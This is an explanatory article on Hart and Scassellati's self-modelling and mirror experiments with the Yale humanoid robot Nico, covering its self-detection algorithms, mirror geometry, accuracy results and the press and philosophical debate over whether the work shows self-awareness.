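# Hart and Scassellati's Robot Self-Modelling and Mirror Experiments at Yale

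## Nico, the mark test and two earlier mirror experiments

Nico is a humanoid robot that the Social Robotics Lab at Yale University built to study how infants learn. In 2012 Justin Hart and Brian Scassellati, in *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, described how Nico could look at its hand in a mirror and work out the hand's position in space, using a model of its arm and cameras that it had learned from its own movements. Robots, including Nico, had already picked out their own moving reflections, but according to Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot*, none had used a reflection to locate a part in three-dimensional space. Most of the attention, however, came from Hart's eventual goal, which was for Nico to see its reflection as an image of itself. Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012), summarising a BBC report, described this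 as the classic test of self-awareness, and much of the press greatly exaggerated the result.

Nico has a head, a torso and one arm, with the proportions of a one-year-old child. The arm has six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), the same as a human arm down to the wrist. The head and neck have seven more, according to Gold and Scassellati (2005), in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*. Each eye has a wide-view and a narrow-view miniature camera, roughly imitating human sight, which is sharp in the middle and poor towards the edges.

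Nico has an infant's proportions because the lab wanted it for studying how children develop. "My real core interest is in human social development," Scassellati said in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*. The lab takes an idea about how children come to do something, builds it into a machine and sees whether it works. Scassellati compared this to an ornithologist building an aeroplane, who will not learn everything about birds but will learn something about the forces they have to deal with. A success on Nico is therefore evidence that a mechanism could be enough for a task, but whether children use that mechanism is a separate question, as Scassellati said.

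### The mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the mark test in 1970, and *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, later described how it came about. Gallup placed a full-length mirror outside the cages of individually housed chimpanzees for ten days. At first the animals treated the reflection as another chimpanzee and made social displays at it. After a few days the displays died away, and the chimpanzees began to groom parts of the body that they could see only in the mirror. They seemed to have recognised themselves, and Gallup devised the mark test to check this.

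Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee and put a red dye on the brow above one eye and on the top half of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and did not irritate the skin. After the animals woke, Gallup watched them without the mirror, and they rarely touched the marks. When he returned the mirror, the chimpanzees looked at their reflections and guided their fingers to the marks, and some of them smelled their fingers afterwards. The period without the mirror was a control, which showed that the animals were not simply scratching an itch. Three species of macaque went through the same procedure and did none of this, even after three weeks with a mirror.

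In 1972 Beulah Amsterdam devised a looser version of the mark test for infants, putting rouge on their noses. Some infants use the reflection to investigate the mark at around 18 months, and most do by two. Nico's body is modelled on that of a child too young to pass the test.

In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) set out the stages of the mark test as a design for a robot. The subject must first recognise the reflection as itself. If it sees a stranger with a spot on the forehead and checks its own forehead just in case, the touch should not count. It must also know what it usually looks like, since otherwise it could take the mark for part of its face, and it must notice the change. Finally, it must find the place on its own head that matches the mark in the mirror, and touch it.

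How animals manage this last step is an open question. Hoffmann and colleagues think it more likely that an animal registers the mark relative to a landmark such as the nose or mouth, then reaches much as it would for something touching its skin. They doubt that animals compute the mark's position from binocular vision and the geometry of reflection.

The first step is to recognize the reflection as oneself, either by appearance or by timing. Recognition by appearance requires a stored picture of oneself that still matches when angle, size or clothing changes, while timing requires only that the image moves when its owner moves. Both early Nico experiments are based on contingency, the match in time between a robot's own motor activity and the motion it sees.

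*Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) reviews the idea's history in infant research. The developmental psychologist John S. Watson found that three-month-olds learn to treat an event as their own doing only if it follows their motor command within a small window of time. Flom and Bahrick put socks with luminous dots on five-month-olds, so that a monitor showed only moving points. The infants could still tell their own live leg movements from a recording of another infant's legs, which suggests that motion alone carries enough information, at least at that age.

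### 2004: learning a delay

*Motion-Based Robotic Self-Recognition* (2004), by Philipp Michel, Kevin Gold and Scassellati, describes a program that used contingency to identify Nico's own motion. Nico moved its arm at random, and for each movement the program measured the time between sending the motor command and detecting new motion in the camera image, which was about half a second. It used these measurements to set a window of acceptable delays, then labelled as "self" any later motion that first appeared inside that window.

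Gold and Scassellati described the method again in 2005, this time keeping only the middle 95 per cent of the delays, because camera noise made some readings too early and slight wrist movements made others too late.

Nico needed little training. In the 2005 version, the window widened until Nico had taken about 20 measurements, and it changed negligibly after about two minutes of training.

People could fool Nico, however. In the 2005 trials, a volunteer shook her hand as soon as Nico moved, and Nico labelled some part of the hand "self" in 15 of 44 attempts. Gold and Scassellati attributed much of the error to noisy motion data. Their software compared successive frames, so it generally detected motion only at the edges of the arm, and it could miss a black arm passing over a dark shadow entirely.

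Better cameras would not have solved the problem, though. Nico's delays varied over a range of almost 400 milliseconds, and a person can react to something they see in roughly 250. A program that uses only the start time of a motion cannot distinguish the robot's arm from a hand that starts moving within the same fraction of a second.

The team also gave Nico a basic trial with a mirror. The program labelled the moving reflection of the arm as "self" because a reflection starts to move at the same moment as the thing it reflects. The program had no kinematic model, meaning equations for turning the arm's joint angles into the position of the hand, so it did not predict where the arm should appear. Gold and Scassellati considered the lack of a model an advantage, since Nico could find its hand in a mirror as easily as it could find the hand itself.

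But the label lasted only as long as the movement. Nico's head and torso never received it, and neither did a resting arm. Gold and Scassellati wrote in 2005 that Nico could not yet pass the mark test because, until the label covered its whole body, the robot could not connect a touch on itself with the figure in the mirror.

### 2007: three competing models

Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, dropped the window. Their program tracked each object in view over time and repeatedly assessed which of three models best explained the object's movements, based on whether Nico's motors were running and whether the object was moving at each moment.

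Under the "inanimate" model, an object appears to move only through sensor noise or because someone has dropped it. This model has one number, the probability of random motion at any given moment. The "self" model has two, the probabilities of seeing motion when the motors are running and when they are not. The third model, "animate other", covers people.

Nico learned the numbers by watching its own arm for four minutes, with no mirror and no feedback about right and wrong answers. The arm made a sweep of about a second roughly every five seconds. The view also contained light fixtures and, now and then, students passing in the hall. All three probabilities began at 0.5, which is a silly value for any of them, and the program adjusted them by counting. Each time it saw an object move or stay still, it added the observation to the tally for the "self" model in proportion to how strongly it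 currently took that object to be "self", and did likewise for "inanimate". The values settled at about

- P(motion given motor activity) = 0.73
- P(motion given none) = 0.11
- P(random motion) = 0.020

Nobody had told the program that running motors make motion more likely. It got that from the data.

Before any evidence, the program gives "inanimate" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two models 0.1, because most things in a room are neither the robot nor a person. If an object then moves in a single frame while Nico's motors are running, the prior times the probability of the observation is 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073 for "self" and 0.8 × 0.020 = 0.016 for "inanimate". That frame changes the odds from eight to one against "self" to more than four to one in favour, and each further frame of the same kind multiplies them by about 36. A frame in which the motors run and the object stays still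 lowers the odds by a factor of only about 3.6 (0.98 against 0.27), so the program can tolerate many missed detections.

The "animate other" model treats a person as having something like motors that produce visible motion, though Nico has no access to them. Gold and Scassellati therefore copied the "self" model, with the same values of 0.73 and 0.11, and treated the motor state as hidden. The program infers from the motion whether the person is currently "on" or "off". It estimates the chances of switching between the two from the robot's own record of starting and stopping. Copying the model also saved computation, because learning a separate model with hidden states would have required repeated passes over all the data.

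At the first frame the hidden state is a coin toss, so the probability of motion is halfway between 0.73 and 0.11, or 0.42. (This leaves out the small adjustment for switching.) The full comparison after one frame is then:

| Model | Prior | Probability of the observed motion | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 56% |
| Animate other | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.042 | 32% |
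| Inanimate | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 12% |

The "self" model is ahead at this point, but a moving person would have produced exactly the same frame. The program can tell the two apart once Nico stops. A reflected arm stops too, as the "self" model predicts. If a person keeps moving, the "self" model gives each frame a probability of only 0.11, while the "animate other" model gives it about 0.65 once the program has inferred that the person is "on". At about nine frames a second, with Nico at rest for most of every five seconds, the program soon has enough frames to distinguish a person from a reflection. It uses the whole pattern of starts and stops, whereas the 2004 program used only the moment of onset.

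For the test, Gold and Scassellati froze the learned values and put Nico in front of a mirror. They then had it watch Gold for two minutes while he sat nearly still, drank from a bottle of water and juggled. Gold did not see how the program was classifying him. They ran the procedure 20 times, with Nico learning from scratch each time. In every run, the program classified the mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement and Gold as "animate other" almost at once, and neither classification changed afterward. Its confidence that the mirror image was "self" dipped now and then, probably because the motors took a moment to reach a speed that the camera could detect.

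The score of twenty out of twenty is strong evidence that the method works on the mirror image, but weaker evidence that it works on people, because the only person in the formal test was one of the two researchers. Stoytchev later wrote that the 2007 method still worked when a person mimicked the robot, but the trials that Gold and Scassellati describe include no mimicry. Such trials would have been useful, because the earlier program had misclassified a hand that moved in response to the robot's about a third of the time.

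Gold and Scassellati took the result as support for the view that recognising a reflection needs no social understanding, but they acknowledged two gaps between Nico's abilities and those needed for the mark test. Nico had not learned what it looked like, so it could not have noticed a mark, and it could not relate a place on the mirror image to a place on its body. They thought neither gap very serious. The robot could learn its appearance from the parts of the image it had already labelled "self". As for the second gap, Robert Epstein and colleagues had trained pigeons in 1981 to use a mirror to find blue dots on their own bodies.

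Gallup and colleagues dismiss the pigeon experiment. They argue that training a bird to peck at marks is like teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and when they wrote, other researchers had found the result difficult or impossible to repeat. Gold and Scassellati claimed only that a fairly simple creature can learn the mapping from mirror to body. The objection about training does little to weaken that claim, but the difficulty of repeating the result weakens it more.

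Neither of Nico's programs, from 2004 and 2007, had the information needed for the mapping. Stoytchev distinguishes self-detection, which is possible using timing, from self-recognition, which requires a much more detailed representation of the body. Both programs worked on patches of a flat camera image. With a mirror in view, the 2007 program could label both the real arm and the reflected one "self", but it could not register that the second was an image of the first. It also did not represent the position in space of the arm, the mirror or anything else in the room.

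## How Nico learned a model of its arm and used it to read a mirror

Hart and Scassellati filled the gap with a self-model, their term for the model Nico had learned of its own body and senses. Nico could compare the hand position given by this model with the hand's apparent position in a mirror, and use the difference to work out how the mirror affected everything else it reflected.

The self-model came before the mirror experiment. Hart and Scassellati (2010), in *Robotic Self-Models Inspired by Human Development*, wanted robots to reason about themselves as well as the world. UT Austin's page *Justin Hart* lists two later papers on the subject, *A Robotic Model of the Ecological Self* (2011) and *Robot Self-Modeling* (2017). "Ecological self" is the psychologist Ulric Neisser's term for knowledge of oneself as a body situated in its surroundings and acting on them.

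### Learning the arm

Engineers normally write the description of a robot's body themselves. Hart said in Nanowerk's *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012) that other robots had learned about the outside world from experience, but designers had generally built in the robots' information about themselves. A built-in description may not fit the machine. Scassellati told Yale Daily News that even robots from the same assembly line differ slightly and then wear differently. Small differences matter at the end of an arm. If a shoulder sensor reads two degrees too high, the hand of a 30-centimetre arm is about a centimetre from its modelled position.

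A kinematic model calculates the hand's position by starting at the shoulder and adding one segment at a time. For a simple arm that has two joints and moves only in a flat plane, the equations are

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where a and b are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the shoulder and elbow. The angles change with every movement, and sensors in the joints report them. The lengths stay the same, so a robot can learn them by comparing the position it calculates with the position it sees.

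Suppose both lengths are thought to be 15 cm, the shoulder is at 0° and the elbow is at 90°. The model places the hand at (15, 15), but the cameras locate it at (16, 15). Perhaps the upper arm is really 16 cm long, or perhaps the elbow is bent about four degrees less than its sensor indicates. One pose isn't enough to tell which. If the robot then straightens its elbow, a longer upper arm would put the hand a centimetre farther out than expected, whereas a faulty elbow reading would put it a centimetre to one side. Nico's arm has six degrees of freedom and moves in three dimensions, so there are more numbers to find, but the principle is the same. The usual way to find them is to record many poses and adjust the numbers until the total difference between the predicted and observed hand positions is as small as possible.

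Nico saw its hand through a pair of cameras. The hand appeared in a slightly different place in each image, and the size of this difference gave the hand's distance. To use that distance, Nico also needed to learn how the cameras were placed relative to the arm. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the techniques in Hart's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Robot Self-Modeling*, as kinematics, computer vision and epipolar geometry. Epipolar geometry is the geometry of two views of one scene. Once the relation between two cameras is known, a point in one image must lie along a particular line in the other.

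Nico recognised its hand by a visual token attached to it, according to Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*. Hart explained there that the robot watched its arm move and learned the arm's structure, how it moved through space and how it related to the field of view. Nico could then predict where its hand would be in space after a movement and where it would appear in each camera's image.

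### Finding the viewpoint behind the mirror

A flat mirror makes an object appear as far behind the glass as it really is in front. Hart pointed out that a robot will hit the glass if it treats the image as a real object and reaches for it. This is still a practical problem. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw current robot-control programs reach towards reflected objects.

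Hart and Scassellati treated the mirror as a second point of view, an approach they called mirror perspective-taking. A camera pointed at a mirror records what an imaginary camera behind the glass, called the virtual camera, would record if it faced the room, with left and right swapped. Once Nico has found the virtual camera's position and direction, it can treat a reflection as a view of the real scene from that position.

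Textbook geometry shows why this works, though Nico's program need not have used the same equations. Let n be an arrow of length one at right angles to the glass, and let d be the distance from the origin to the glass in that direction. A point x then appears at

x′ = x − 2(n·x − d)n

The bracketed term is the point's distance from the glass, negative if the point is on the robot's side. Subtracting it once would move the point onto the glass, so subtracting it twice moves the point the same distance beyond the glass.

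If one of Nico's cameras is at the origin and a mirror is one metre in front of it, then n = (1, 0, 0) and d = 1. A hand at (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) is 0.6 m from the glass, so its image appears 0.6 m behind the glass, at (1.6, 0.1, 0.2). The same formula moves the camera from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), the position of the virtual camera. The distance from the real camera to the reflected hand is 1.62 m, the same as the distance from the virtual camera to the real hand.

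Nico had to solve this problem in reverse, because it did not have the mirror's position. The self-model made that possible. If Nico has both the hand's true position x, from the kinematic model, and its apparent position x′, from the cameras, then

n = (x′ − x) / |x′ − x|

d = n·(x + x′) / 2

The mirror crosses the line from the hand to its image at a right angle, at the line's midpoint. In the example, the line from (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.1, 0.2) runs along the first axis and its midpoint is (1, 0.1, 0.2), so the mirror is one metre away and faces the camera squarely. Without the kinematic model, Nico would have only x′ and could not locate the mirror, because a hand near one mirror can produce the same image as a hand farther from another.

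One pose would be enough if the measurements were perfect. But suppose the cameras place the reflected hand 2 cm too far to one side, at (1.6, 0.12, 0.2). The calculated mirror is then tilted by about one degree, and the virtual camera moves sideways by 3.3 cm, more than the original error. Nico therefore looked at its hand in several distinct poses and found a viewpoint consistent with all of them. In the example, this means choosing the n and d that minimize the total squared distance between the predicted and observed images. If the errors in different poses are independent, using nine poses reduces the typical error to about a third of what one pose gives.

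Even without noise, the program would also need several poses if it worked from single flat images. The example assumes that two cameras have already given the image's position in three dimensions. A single flat image gives only two numbers, the marker's horizontal and vertical position. A mirror's position involves three unknowns (two for its tilt and one for its distance), so the program needs at least two poses. If it treats the viewpoint as a camera that could be anywhere and face any way, there are six unknowns, and it needs at least three poses.

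After finding the mirror, the robot can apply the formula to things other than its hand. A cup that appears at (1.3, −0.2, 0.1), 30 cm behind the glass, is really at (0.7, −0.2, 0.1), 30 cm in front of it. If the robot turns its head, its cameras and their virtual twins move, but it can calculate the new viewpoints as long as the mirror stays in place. If somebody moves the mirror, the robot has to look at its hand again.

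Roboticists had used mirrors with robot arms before. In *The narcissistic robot* (2010), a camera mounted on a robot's hand captured images of the arm and its tool in a mirror. These images helped the researchers establish a model of the robot's body by calibrating the arm without an accurate external reference. Hart and Scassellati instead used a model of the robot's body to interpret the mirror.

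### How accurate was it?

Hart and Scassellati tested the system in three dimensions by comparing the hand's position reconstructed from the camera images with its position in the kinematic model. They also tested it in two dimensions by comparing the hand's predicted position in an image with the marker's actual position. The table gives the mean disagreement.

| Comparison | Hand seen directly | Hand seen in the mirror | Ratio |
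|---|---|---|---|
| Position in space | 5.12 mm | 31.55 mm | 6.2 |
| Position in the image | 5.66 pixels | 18.47 pixels | 3.3 |

The mirror made both results considerably worse. Some of this is expected, because light from a reflected hand travels farther to the camera. In the worked example, the hand is 0.46 m from the camera directly and 1.62 m away through the mirror. A one-pixel error therefore corresponds to a sideways error about three and a half times as large as it would without the mirror, and depth errors grow faster, roughly with the square of the distance.

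Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though. A given error in space covers fewer pixels when it is farther away, so distance alone should have reduced the disagreement in the image, but it more than tripled. The most likely cause is error in the estimated viewpoint, perhaps made worse by a smaller, less distinct marker in the reflection. With the hand 60 cm from the glass, as in the example, an error of only one and a half degrees in the mirror's tilt is enough to displace the hand by 31 mm.

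The figures measure how well the parts of Nico's system agreed with each other. Hart and Scassellati compared camera measurements with a model that Nico had learned through those same cameras, not with an independent measurement of the hand's position. Close agreement rules out many errors, since a badly wrong arm length would make the model misplace the hand in some poses. But if the arm model and the cameras shared an error, such as a scale that made every length two per cent too long, none of the four figures would show it.

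New Scientist's *Robot learns to recognise itself in the mirror* (2012) gave the accuracy as 2 centimetres "in any dimension", which looks better than 31.55 mm. The two figures can be compatible. The larger one is a straight-line distance, which combines the errors along three axes:

distance = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²)

If the errors along the three axes are equal, each is 31.55 mm / √3, or about 18 mm, which rounds to 2 cm. But if the error in depth were twice each of the other two, it would be about 26 mm and the others about 13 mm. Since 31.55 mm is a mean, the hand must also have been farther off than that some of the time, so 2 cm is better read as a typical error along one axis than as a limit.

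Whether a two-centimetre margin is poor depends on the task. Gizmodo considered it very poor, and it would be too large for picking up a pin. A robot aiming at a small spot on its forehead could also easily miss. But the first reach does not have to be exact. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that an animal or infant that misses the mark might feel its way there, or watch its hand in the mirror and correct the movement. A robot that missed by two or three centimetres would be close enough to try either.

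### What Nico learned and what it was given

Hart told New Scientist, "What excites me is that the robot has learned a model of itself." That fairly describes the arm and camera model, but Hart and Scassellati also gave Nico a lot to start with.

| Part of the problem | What Nico learned | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Its structure and how it moves | The general form of a kinematic model |
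| Cameras | Their relation to the arm | The general form of a camera model |
| Hand | Where to expect it after a movement | A marker that identified it |
| Mirror | The viewpoint it provides | The fact that a mirror was there |

The marker mattered most for the comparison with animals. The 2012 program treated the marker in the mirror as Nico's own hand, so its results are about locating the hand rather than working out whose it was. The 2007 program had addressed that question by comparing the timing of movements, and New Scientist presented the earlier result as another skill Nico would need for the mark test. A robot could use timing to identify its reflection and then geometry to locate it.

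Hart and Scassellati made the learning much easier by supplying the form of the models. Nico's software already described arms as rigid segments and a camera as projecting a scene onto a flat image, so it only had to find the numbers that made those descriptions fit the robot's own body. Similarly, a program designed to expect a reflection can search for the viewpoint that best explains it without determining whether it is viewing a mirror, a window or another robot, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees were not given that information.

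The evaluation also measured accuracy only for Nico's own hand, although Hart and Scassellati presented mirror perspective-taking as a way to locate any reflected object. The geometry would work equally well for a cup in the same position, but finding the cup in both images might well be harder because it has no marker chosen for easy tracking.

Nico had no model of its head or torso, and the experiment did not include a mark for it to find. The team planned to teach it the position, shape, colour and texture of its head and torso. Hart told Yale Daily News that in the intended test, Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, Hart would change something about its appearance, and Nico would use a reflection to identify where it had changed. Science Illustrated reported that Nico had already passed the mirror test, but in the same article Hart distinguished the experiment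 from Gallup's and said it was specifically about using a mirror for spatial reasoning.

### Tools and damage

A learned model of the arm has uses that do not involve mirrors. Hart told Science Illustrated that he had already demonstrated Nico adjusting its model to use tools. Geometrically, a tool held firmly in the hand is an extra segment at the end of the arm, and three numbers describe the fixed position of its tip relative to the hand. If the robot can see the tip in a few poses, it can work out those numbers and add them to the model without relearning the shoulder or elbow. It can then aim the tip as it aims the hand.

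Hart and Scassellati also envisioned a robot learning how its body and the objects around it affect each other. In a passage that Nanowerk quotes, they consider a block in Nico's gripper. Nico always controls the gripper, but it controls the block only while the gripper holds it. Objects also affect each other, as when one ball hits another. By learning these relations, they wrote, a robot could learn to use one object to act on another. This goes well beyond adding a segment to an arm, because the robot would have to learn what a tool does as well as where its tip is. They described this as a future ability, and Nanowerk likewise wrote that Nico would "soon learn" how its body could cause changes in objects.

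Hart said that adaptations like those for tools could also let a robot compensate for damage, though this had not yet been done. Hart gave Yale Daily News the example of a car that notices a burst tyre and adjusts its steering. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at the Honda Research Institute, replied that cars already had sensors to detect a flat tyre, but thought this kind of self-adjustment was feasible in the near future for a robot with a working model of itself. A tyre sensor detects only the fault it was designed for, but a robot that predicts where its hand should be can detect a bent forearm, a slipped joint or a knocked camera, because each causes a mismatch between the hand's predicted and observed positions.

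The smallest fault Nico could detect would depend on the model's normal error. Seen directly, Nico's hand was on average about 5 mm from its predicted position, so a bend that moved it by 3 cm would stand out. In the mirror, the error was ordinarily 3 cm, so the same bend could easily go unnoticed. After detecting a fault, the robot would still have to find which part of the model had changed. Hart complained that engineers did not update their models at all: "We should be able to change models if a robot damages or degrades."

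## Was this a step towards self-awareness? The claim and the objections

A robot that can correct the model of its own arm is useful whether or not this is called self-awareness. Hart and Scassellati did connect their work with self-awareness, but in a fairly modest sense. They did not use the word in the abstract of their 2012 paper, where they wrote instead of "self-knowledge" and compared what Nico had learned to an early form of it in infants, who learn about their bodies and senses by using them together.

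The comparison draws on Neisser's idea of the ecological self. Pointeau and Dominey (2017), in *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self*, list the four other kinds of self that Neisser distinguished:

- the interpersonal self, a person dealing with another person
- the conceptual self, a person's idea of their own more or less lasting characteristics
- the temporally extended self, a person's life story as they remember and tell it
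- the private self, which appears when a child understands that nobody else has access to its thoughts and dreams

Neisser thought that the ecological self develops first and that infants have it from a very early age. Infants start to pass the mark test only at around 18 months, so a child can have an ecological self long before passing it.

Hart argued that robots had lacked even this much because their designers supplied the body model. Nico had learned its own model and then used it to work out something about another object, the mirror. Hart told Science Illustrated that using the model this way made the work exciting in terms of self-awareness.

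That is a low standard, since a factory arm that measures the errors in its own joints and uses the corrected figures to pick up a part has also learned about itself and applied the knowledge to something else. Hart could reply that Nico's inference was more unusual, because the robot used its body to work out how a mirror was changing its view of the room. This makes Nico's reasoning more sophisticated than the factory arm's, but not obviously different in kind.

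Hart told Yale Daily News that a self-aware robot is one programmed to know itself, and that it does not think or feel. In BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror*, he called the work an important step but "not the endgame of artificial intelligence". He told Science Illustrated much the same about self-awareness in general.

Hart had seen how readily people credit Nico with a mind. In early 2010 he ran a study in which Nico played rock-paper-scissors and occasionally cheated. The participants grew angry and blamed the robot, and Hart concluded that they were attributing agency to it.

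### How the claim grew in the press

On 22 August 2012 New Scientist reported that Nico could recognise its reflection, and called this a step towards "true self-awareness". The article also listed what Nico still had to learn before it could take the mark test. BBC News reported that Nico "could soon pass" the test but had so far recognised only the reflection of its arm.

Some of this caution disappeared when other outlets shortened the story. Hart had told BBC News that his approach was "based on appearance rather than motion" while explaining that he wanted Nico to pass the full test. Physics Today, summarising the BBC report on 27 August, wrote that the robot could already recognise its arm by appearance alone, but Nico identified its hand by the marker attached to it. A day later Science Illustrated reported that Nico had passed the mirror test, and according to Gizmodo, the website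 KurzweilAI announced that Nico had achieved self-awareness.

*Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012), an article on the science news site Phys.org, made a smaller mistake. It listed feet and legs among the parts that Nico would learn to locate next, but Nico has neither. Big Think was more careful and reported that no robot had yet passed the classic test.

Yale had given journalists some encouragement. Its own account, which Nanowerk republished, described the project as research into human self-awareness and quoted Hart and Scassellati calling the mirror work a "significant step" towards robots that learn about their bodies and appearance. The account also stated plainly that no robot had passed the mark test. But it used "self-awareness" to mean an infant's knowledge of its body, while many readers would have taken the word to mean the capacity attributed to Gallup's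 chimpanzees. Those readers could easily have mistaken a step towards bodily knowledge for a step towards that capacity.

### Did Nico identify itself?

Gizmodo's io9 section was right about the main fact in its rebuttal, that Nico had not taken the mark test. It was less fair to accuse BBC News of making the same mistake as New Scientist by writing that such self-awareness "would represent a step" towards thinking robots, because the BBC's sentence was about a test Nico had yet to take.

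Gizmodo also objected that Nico had not identified itself, because it had only found the position of its arm from visual data. The objection is right about identity, because the marker already identified the hand in the mirror as Nico's.

However, the geometry could have provided a check on whether the hand was Nico's. A single mirror position should account for every pose if the marker is on Nico's hand, but no single position will fit if it is on someone else's, because the reflected marker will not follow Nico's joint angles. With nine poses and three coordinates for each, 27 measurements have to agree with a mirror position described by only three numbers. Hart and Scassellati tested how accurately the system located Nico's hand, but that does not show whether it would reject someone else's.

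Gizmodo's description is also incomplete, because it leaves out the learned arm model, and Hart's claim about self-knowledge rests on that model.

Gizmodo argued that real self-awareness requires introspection and the ability to distinguish oneself as an individual. It credited humans, great apes, dolphins and elephants with both, and named several brain regions involved, including the thalamus. However, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, people have often concluded that a species is self-aware because its members passed the mark test. If passing is enough to show introspection in an elephant, it should be at least some evidence of introspection in a robot. But if a robot could pass without introspection, then passing does not establish it in elephants either.

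An elephant's brain has a good deal in common with a human brain, so similar behaviour in front of a mirror is more likely to have a similar cause. This reasoning doesn't extend to Nico, because its software doesn't resemble a human brain in the same way.

### Looking inside the program

Goswami, the Honda scientist, told Yale Daily News that a robot could never be self-aware in the way an animal can. He was talking about the planned mark test, and he called the limited kind of self-awareness the Yale team wanted to test for "purely an image-processing program".

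That could well have been true of the final stage of the test. Once Nico had a model of its body and colouring, a program could predict what the mirror should show, subtract this from the camera image and report whatever was left. But that description fits the 2012 system poorly, because the system needed the arm model as well as the images.

An animal that notices a mark in a mirror is also processing an image, so Goswami needs a further reason why the robot's "image processing" cannot amount to self-awareness. His example of a robot programmed to halt at the top of a staircase suggests one. The robot stops because a sensor reading triggers a command, not because it fears falling. This is an argument about feeling, and Hart had already said that a self-aware robot would not have feelings.

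A more general objection came up in *Yale Creates First Self-Aware Robot?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the Yale Daily News article. One contributor compared the mark test to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The contributor argued that both test behaviour, whereas self-awareness is a capacity, so judging it requires looking at how the program produced the behaviour. Another contributor thought that passing the mark test was meaningful in animals because it went along with intelligence, and doubted that the two would go together in robots.

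A robot's pass might not be evidence of self-awareness, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 60 per cent of self-aware species would pass the mark test and only 5 per cent of other species would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a species is self-aware by 12. But if competent builders have spent two years getting a robot to pass, it might have a 90 per cent chance of passing whether it is self-aware or not. Its pass then multiplies the odds by one, so it provides no evidence. A failure can also be uninformative, as the forum's example of a man born blind shows.

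Researchers can read Nico's program, an advantage they lack when they study elephants. As Hart and Scassellati describe it, the program contains a learned model of the arm, and the mirror result depends on that model. They describe nothing that corresponds to a thought about Nico's own thoughts or to an idea of Nico as one individual among others. Their description therefore supports the claim about bodily self-knowledge, but no stronger claim.

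### Doubts inside the lab

Scassellati's group had raised its own doubts before 2012. In their 2004 paper, Michel, Gold and Scassellati considered it premature to call a robot self-aware just because it recognised its own motion. In 2007, Gold and Scassellati questioned the mark test itself.

Gallup had linked mirror self-recognition to social understanding. The two seem to develop together, as infants start to recognise themselves within a few months of showing sympathy for other people's distress. But Nico had no social understanding and had still distinguished its reflection from a person. Gold and Scassellati suggested that the mark test might have nothing to do with self-awareness and measure only how well an organism adapts to new kinds of visual feedback.

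Scassellati was blunter when he discussed the early motion-matching work with Yale Alumni Magazine. He said that Nico used "this dumb simple algorithm" and that perhaps people should stop thinking of mirror recognition as high-level and complex. He also said that self-awareness generally implies an ability to think and reflect about oneself. The magazine noted that Nico does not have this ability.

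This is hard to reconcile with a project on self-awareness that aimed to pass the mark test. If the lab was right in 2007, passing would have been weak evidence of self-awareness in any robot, including Nico.

The two positions can both be true if Scassellati was denying that Nico could reflect on itself and Hart was claiming that it had knowledge of its body. Hart's claim depended on how Nico had acquired and used that knowledge, so it would hold even if the mark test proved nothing. Scassellati's wording in the Yale Daily News fits this reading. He said Hart's research proposed that robots could show some of the characteristics that qualify as self-awareness. But Hart was also willing to use the phrase "a self-aware robot", which suggests a good deal more than having some of those characteristics.

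The 2012 experiment made progress on a question Gold and Scassellati had left open, which was why chimpanzees need days with a mirror when Nico had learned in four minutes. Gold and Scassellati thought primates might be slower because they have richer models of their own movement. Such a model would include expectations about where a limb should appear, and a mirror would violate them. By 2012 Nico had such expectations, and used the mismatch to find the mirror.

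Gold and Scassellati had also guessed that the hardest thing to reproduce would be the human understanding that a mirror image is an illusion or a representation of the self. Nico's program reproduced part of this by using geometry to treat the reflected hand as a view of a real hand somewhere else, but it had no wider concept of a self for the image to represent.

The earlier work is a problem for Hart's argument, because the 2007 program also applied knowledge about Nico to other things, namely reflections and people. If that program was a dumb, simple algorithm, the 2012 system looks like a cleverer algorithm with more geometry, and it isn't clear at what point self-awareness would have begun. Hart's best answer is probably that there is no such point and self-awareness increases gradually as the model improves.

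### What happened to the mark test

In August 2012, Phys.org reported that Hart and Scassellati expected Nico to pass the full test within a couple of months, while BBC News gave the timing as "the coming months" and added that Hart would publish his findings in the spring. Hart told Yale Daily News he planned to run the test within the next few months. That article probably dates from autumn 2012, because it describes him as a doctoral candidate in the class of 2013 and its timetable is similar to those in the August reports.

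There is no known report that Nico took the mark test. In a 2020 review of work on robots and mirrors, Hoffmann and colleagues described the techniques in Hart's 2014 thesis but did not credit Nico with passing the test, although they had credited another team's robot with passing in the previous sentence. UT Austin's selection of Hart's publications includes no title that mentions the test.

This is fairly good evidence that Nico never passed, since a lab that had announced the attempt so publicly would have had every reason to announce a success. It is much weaker evidence that Hart never tried, because a one-sentence summary of the thesis could easily omit a failed or partial attempt.

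### Where the sides part

Hart's case depends on the idea that self-awareness comes in degrees, and that knowledge of the body is the lowest degree. Others have taken a similar view. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the primatologist Frans de Waal, who rejects a "Big Bang" theory in which a species either has self-awareness or lacks it. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist at the University of Technology Sydney, told New Scientist that many robots could look down at their feet without recognising them as their own, which she treated as a lack of self-awareness. Hod Lipson later called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", according to Columbia Engineering.

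In 1977 Gallup accepted that many organisms are conscious of features of themselves through sight, touch and other feedback, but he held that self-consciousness is something quite different. If he is right, Nico could go on improving its body model indefinitely without getting any closer to self-consciousness.

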